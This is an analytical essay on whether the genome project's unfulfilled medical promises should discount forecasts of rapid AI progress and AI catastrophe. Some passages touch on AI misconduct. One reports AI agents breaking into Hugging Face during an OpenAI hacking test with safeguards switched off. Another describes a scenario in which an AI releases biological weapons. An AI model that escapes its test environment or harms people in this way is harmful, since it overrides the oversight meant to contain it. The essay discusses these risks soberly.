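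Drugs are further behind. Investors and companies spent more than $70 billion on AI in the life sciences between 2020 and 2024, according to Transformer, but as of August 2026 no drug that its makers called AI-discovered had reached the market. People also use that label loosely. Moderna used machine learning to develop a cancer vaccine that made headlines that month, and enthusiasts credited AI with discovering it, although the vaccine was in human trials before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

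Early trial results are mixed. Jayatunga and colleagues, most at the Boston Consulting Group, counted the results of AI-discovered drugs up to the end of 2023. Of the 24 that had finished Phase I, which mainly tests safety, 21 had succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate. In Phase II, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 had succeeded. The industry average is about 28 percent, and at that rate ten drugs would produce four or more successes by chance about 30 percent of the time. AI seems to produce safer molecules, but there is not yet good evidence that it picks better targets.

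Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is the best test so far because AI both suggested the target and designed the molecule. It is intended to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly scarring of the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients in China, published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 milliliters more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The highest-dose group had only 18 people, so the result needs confirming in a larger trial. Insilico went from choosing the target to the first safety trial in about two and a half years, which is very fast. The trial in patients then took about as long again to run and publish.

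The drug furthest in development is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Tummino's company, Nimbus, designed with the help of computer simulations of how molecules bind. Nimbus sold it to Takeda for $4 billion up front, and Takeda announced in December 2025 that it had succeeded in two late-stage trials. People disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug, because the simulations relied heavily on physics, and chemists made many of the decisions. Evidence from human genetics strongly supported its target, a protein called TYK2, before the trials began.

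Amodei's argument depends more on new tools than on single drugs, and in September 2026 Anthropic announced a possible example. According to Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, Claude had discovered a molecular machine that may be a new mechanism for editing genes. CRISPR took 11 years to go from laboratory tool to approved treatment, and at that pace the first medicine from Claude's discovery would arrive in 2037.

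## What the genome record can and cannot say about forecasts of rapid AI

People who bring up the Human Genome Project in arguments about AI rarely spell out their reasoning. In full, it goes roughly like this:

1. Around 2000, experts who stood to gain from the genome project promised that it would soon transform medicine.
2. The change came slowly, and much of it never came.
3. The people who now promise rapid change from AI are also experts who stand to gain.
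4. Promises that resemble each other in this way tend to turn out alike.
5. So we should discount the AI promises.

The history behind biologists' distrust is mostly right. Experts with a stake in the project did promise medical advances, though "soon" overstates their promises a little, since Collins allowed ten years for tests and twenty for drugs. Change was also slow, at least for common diseases. But the forecasts about sequencing came true early, and anyone who says the genome forecasts failed has left those out.

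Forecasts of rapid AI progress only partly resemble the genome project's promises. Amodei and Hassabis run companies that need investors, as Venter did, but many such forecasts come from people outside the companies. The technologies also differ, because Amodei expects AI to interpret biological data as well as produce it. The genome project's history cannot settle whether he is right. If he is, AI will remove one of the main obstacles that delayed the genome's medical results, although clinical trials will remain. Otherwise, AI will be one more source of data and suggestions for busy biologists, and the comparison will fit well.

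Amodei accepts some of this history. He writes that mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists have been moving into biology for 30 years, with much success but without the transformation people first hoped for. But he doesn't think their experience is a guide to AI that can do a biologist's whole job.

That leaves the assumption that similar promises turn out alike. The whole argument depends on it, and hardly anyone defends it.

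### How much a bold promise should count

Suppose that 30 of every 100 new technologies deliver, and that bold promises come before 80 percent of those that deliver and 90 percent of those that disappoint. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Bold promises come with 63 of the 70 technologies that disappoint and 24 of the 30 that deliver. So 24 of the 87 technologies with a bold promise deliver, and hearing the promise should lower your estimate of the chance that a technology will deliver from 30 percent to 27.6 percent.

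The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the promise = odds before × (0.80 ÷ 0.90).

The promise multiplies the odds by 0.89, wherever you start.

| Chance that the technology delivers | After a bold promise | After no bold promise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 18% |
| 30% | 28% | 46% |
| 50% | 47% | 67% |

A lack of promises would be much better evidence, but it is rare. In the example, only 13 technologies in 100 arrive without them.

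Promises count for so little here because promoters of technologies that succeed make bold promises almost as often as promoters of those that fail. Hype would be strong evidence of failure only if successful technologies usually came without it. If bold promises preceded only 30 percent of successes, hearing one would cut the chance of success from 30 percent to 12.5 percent.

A drug developer could fairly reply that the problem is this particular promise, to end four kinds of disease in ten years. Medicine has rarely ended a common disease except with vaccines, and a typical drug spends ten years in trials and review. Those reasons for doubt have little to do with hype. Someone who already gives the forecast a 2 percent chance because of them should go down only to about 1.8 percent on hearing Amodei promise it.

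### A sample of one

If you have no idea how often grand scientific promises fail and treat every failure rate as equally likely, seeing one promise fail raises your best estimate of the rate from 50 percent to 67. But the range that is 95 percent likely to contain the true rate still runs from 16 to 99 percent. If you had seen ten promises fail out of ten, the range would start at 72 percent.

Even that assumes you picked the cases at random, but people remember the genome project partly because it disappointed them. The essay from Washington University in St. Louis draws the opposite lesson from the same project, that skeptics of a new technology lack imagination. Both readings have some truth, so the choice between them has to rest on something other than the genome project.

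Reid adds more cases when he cites 55 years of promises to cure all disease. These cases are good evidence against Hassabis's claim that AI could help cure all disease. They are less useful for judging more modest claims, such as that AI will double the number of new drugs each year, because medicine can make a great deal of progress without curing everything.

A fair sample would need a rule for choosing cases, set before anyone looked up how they ended. The rule might cover every research program that an American president announced and that cost over a billion dollars. That would include both the Apollo moon landings and Nixon's war on cancer.

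### Which half of the genome record applies

The Human Genome Project's planners were too cautious about sequencing the genome, while its promoters were far too hopeful about cures. How much to discount an AI forecast therefore depends on what it predicts.

A forecast that an AI model will reach a certain score on a mathematics test by next year is much like the forecast that the Human Genome Project would finish its sequence. Engineers control most of the work, can buy more computers if they fall behind, and can measure their progress every week. If the genome is any guide, they may well reach the score early. A forecast that AI will end cancer by 2036 is much more like Collins's forecast of designer drugs by 2020.

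Amodei's 2024 essay contains both kinds of forecast. His guess that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 is a milestone forecast, and his expectation that decades' worth of biological progress will soon follow is a consequence forecast. A biologist who cites the failed cures to show that powerful AI is far away is wrongly using evidence about consequence forecasts to dispute a milestone forecast.

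The comparison is imperfect because the genome's planners knew they had about 3 billion bases to read, while nobody can say what fraction of powerful AI is finished. In the past, AI researchers who forecast goals this vague expected them far too early. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous collection, includes Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Forecasts could be too early even when the goal was clear. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years, but it took 39. The collection includes no successful forecasts, so it can't show how often AI forecasts fail, but these three men were among the founders of the field.

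### How AI forecasts have done since 2025

The recent record of AI forecasts is very different. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own and those of superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events.

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
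| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI | most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
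| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| National income and employment | most forecasters: no large effect yet | no large effect yet |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies, who had the most to gain from exaggerating, were only a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months.

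Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics. When he predicted it in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy." Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

One reason Todd gives for his errors also applies to the genome. When something grows by a steady multiple, a rise from 2 percent to 4 takes as long as a rise from 10 to 20, but the first looks like almost no progress. The genome centers spent more than eight years on the first 15 percent of the genome and less than two on most of the rest.

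Todd had argued in March 2025 that AI might match human abilities by 2030, so he has a reason to notice fast progress, and 18 months is a short period. The forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* did better than his account might suggest. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. On a test of computer use, they expected 60 percent and the result was 72.6. Their forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low. Still, the large errors were all underestimates.

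A biologist who thinks that AI's abilities are mostly hype has to explain this record, but the record is much less useful for predicting when patients will benefit. None of the forecasts in the table is about health, and 18 months is too short to take a typical drug through trials. Revenue comes closest to measuring AI's practical effects, because customers have to find a product useful enough to pay for, but they can pay billions for help with writing software without anyone becoming healthier.

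The forecast about national income was accurate because most people expected little to happen. Todd had written that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) defend a general version of this view. They think AI is powerful but that its effects will take decades, because people and institutions change their habits slowly. The genome's history fits this view well, since doctors in 2021 still rarely used drug-response tests that worked.

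Some forecasts of AI's consequences have also failed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* that Hinton has since admitted he was wrong about their jobs. AI made radiologists more productive without replacing them, because reading scans is only part of their work.

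AI Forecast Ledger's anonymous website, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), lists Hinton's forecast as a miss, along with Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code by late 2025. The site had settled only five forecasts by September, four of them misses.

### From promised cures to warnings of catastrophe

People who promise cures from AI often also warn of disaster. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10 percent. According to Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, has given figures between one in five and one in three. Someone who remembers the Human Genome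 Project's medical promises might reasonably ask why these forecasts deserve more trust than the promises of cures.

Biologists seldom seem to cite the genome project's promises in print as a reason to doubt AI forecasts. Several critics come close, but none bases the case on what happened to those promises. Steven Salzberg attacks AI companies' claims about DNA but doesn't discuss catastrophe. In Pharyngula's *Biology don’t care* (2026), the biologist PZ Myers complains that AI advocates use the ideas of evolutionary biology crudely and ignorantly. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker, a psychologist, as saying that talk of extinction from AI was "unmoored from evolutionary biology" and the history of technology. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Ball (2026) doubts both Hassabis's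 cures and Hubinger's 10 percent, which he thinks has no basis.

The closest match comes from the journalist Rogers (2023), who recalls in *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI* that leading biologists asked their colleagues in the summer of 1974 to suspend some experiments that moved genes between species. He covered the later meeting at Asilomar in California, where 140 researchers drew up safety rules. Genetic engineering proved far more complicated than anyone there expected, and many diseases turned out to involve hundreds of genes. Rogers thinks AI may prove similarly complicated, which would give people time to prepare before any apocalypse.

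Rogers also makes the doubtful assumption that an AI would have to be conscious to wipe out humanity. A program can pursue a harmful goal without being aware of anything, just as a virus can kill people without being aware of it. There have been no genetic engineering disasters in 50 years, but that may be because researchers followed the rules as well as because the fears were exaggerated. Rogers himself welcomes extra caution.

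Some people who work on biology and AI take the warnings seriously. *Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology"* (2026), by a University of Virginia writer, praises Amodei's essay on the dangers for forcing readers to be more honest about how advances in biology could go wrong. So it is safer to treat the idea that the genome project's failed promises of cures make warnings of catastrophe doubtful as an inference from the genome argument than as something biologists believe.

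### Reasons to discount the warnings as well

The complexity of biology makes weapons hard to design, just as it does cures. In AI 2027, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, an AI releases a dozen biological weapons that spread silently through the world's cities until a chemical spray sets them off. To build them, the AI would have to know how a dozen new organisms behave in billions of different bodies. Biologists can't reliably predict how one plant gene will behave in a bacterium. Explaining why cures would take years, Amodei writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" and that even a country of geniuses would have to wait for experiments, but a weapon designer would have to wait for them too.

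Societies are also hard to predict. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* doubts that any AI, however clever, could predict how a battle will go or steer voters to a chosen result. Chess is a poor comparison because a chess program has all the rules and the position of every piece.

Companies can profit from fear as well as from hope. Ball points out that saying a product could destroy civilization advertises its power. Critics quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Is AI the End of the World as We Know It?* suspect that OpenAI and Anthropic publicize their models' misbehavior to attract buyers for their shares. The center has been consistent, having also criticized Collins's forecasts for genomic medicine.

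Past warnings of doom have a poor record. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) collects some from well-informed people. After the First World War, a British prime minister expected the next war to wipe out European civilization, and in 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau thought the world was moving inescapably toward nuclear war. Both were wrong, but the prime minister's warning was not foolish, since the Second World War killed tens of millions of people.

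No warning of human extinction has ever come true, but this is weak evidence against new warnings, because nobody would be here to count one that had. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* therefore calls the record only a mild comfort.

### Where cures and catastrophes differ

A new drug has to be safe and effective, and a regulator has to agree that it is. Then doctors have to prescribe it and someone has to pay for it. Most of the delays in genomic medicine came from steps like these or from the science behind them, but someone who wants to do harm can skip nearly all of those steps.

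In July 2026 a group of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing a model's hacking abilities. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whom Ball cites, blames OpenAI's poor security, because its engineers had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Her explanation is a good reply to anyone who thinks the software turned evil, but it is less reassuring about the risk, because a careless test was enough to cause the break-in.

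Failure also sets attackers back much less than it does drug developers. A company whose drug fails in late trials may have lost a decade, but a hacker whose attack fails can try again in minutes. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 63 percent. A biological attack would be slower and harder than a cyberattack, but not every attempt would need to succeed.

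Two scientists who stress how little anyone understands the genome see that ignorance as a reason to worry. Venter told Noema that people who edit genes without measuring every other change they cause could do far more harm than good. Doudna was alarmed when researchers edited monkey embryos with the tool she had helped invent, because she saw no technical reason why someone couldn't do the same to humans. In 2018 a scientist in China edited human embryos, although nobody knew how to do it safely, and twins were born.

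The speakers' incentives also differ. Collins and Venter had strong reasons to want people to believe their promises. Coxon left a job at a company that was preparing to sell its shares, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely (Ball, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*). In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus rejects Coxon's forecast but defends him against attacks on his character. Leaving a job is good evidence that someone is sincere but much weaker evidence that they are right. It also doesn't apply to Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic.

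Finally, the consequences of being wrong differ. Suppose a biologist puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent, a tenth of Hubinger's figure, and some precaution would remove a tenth of that risk. The precaution would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 8 million lives on average, so even a very skeptical biologist might want it.

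False alarms also do harm. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, argues that talk of doom may be counterproductive even though the dangers of AI are real. Ball worries that it distracts lawmakers from fraud and deepfakes. Delaying AI as a precaution would also delay any cures it brings. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so if AI were about to end cancer, a year's delay could lead to more deaths than the precaution prevented. But a biologist who doubts Amodei's promises and expects few cures from AI has to think the delay would do little harm.

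These sums are only as good as the probabilities in them, and nobody has a reliable way to get those.

### What to ask a biologist and a forecaster

Arguments about AI often mix up what it can do, what effects that will have, and whether the speaker is honest. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, for example, Alexander (2026) called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonorable before addressing his arguments. A few questions would help a biologist and a forecaster find out what they disagree about.

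The first question, about abilities, is whether by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to plan a biology study, have robots or technicians carry it out, and work out what went wrong when it fails. Amodei would probably say yes and Salzberg no, and they could check who was right in two years.

If they agree on that, they should suppose that such a system exists today and estimate how many new drugs for common diseases regulators will approve by 2036, and how many people will die of cancer that year. Dave Ricks of Eli Lilly, who thinks that proof from trials is the slowest step, could accept everything Amodei believes about AI and still give very different numbers. They should also ask what would stop someone who wanted to kill a million people with the system's help, which a biologist may know more about than the forecaster.

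Asking biologists whether they would believe the same forecast from someone with no financial stake in it would show whether the dispute is about motives. Reid's complaint about incentives suggests that he might trust such a person a little more, but he would still want to know how a protein's shape leads to a cure.

A biologist might still not believe Amodei even if the Human Genome Project had produced all the cures that Clinton hoped for. In that case, the biologist's real objection is probably about trials or the difficulty of biology, and they should argue about that.
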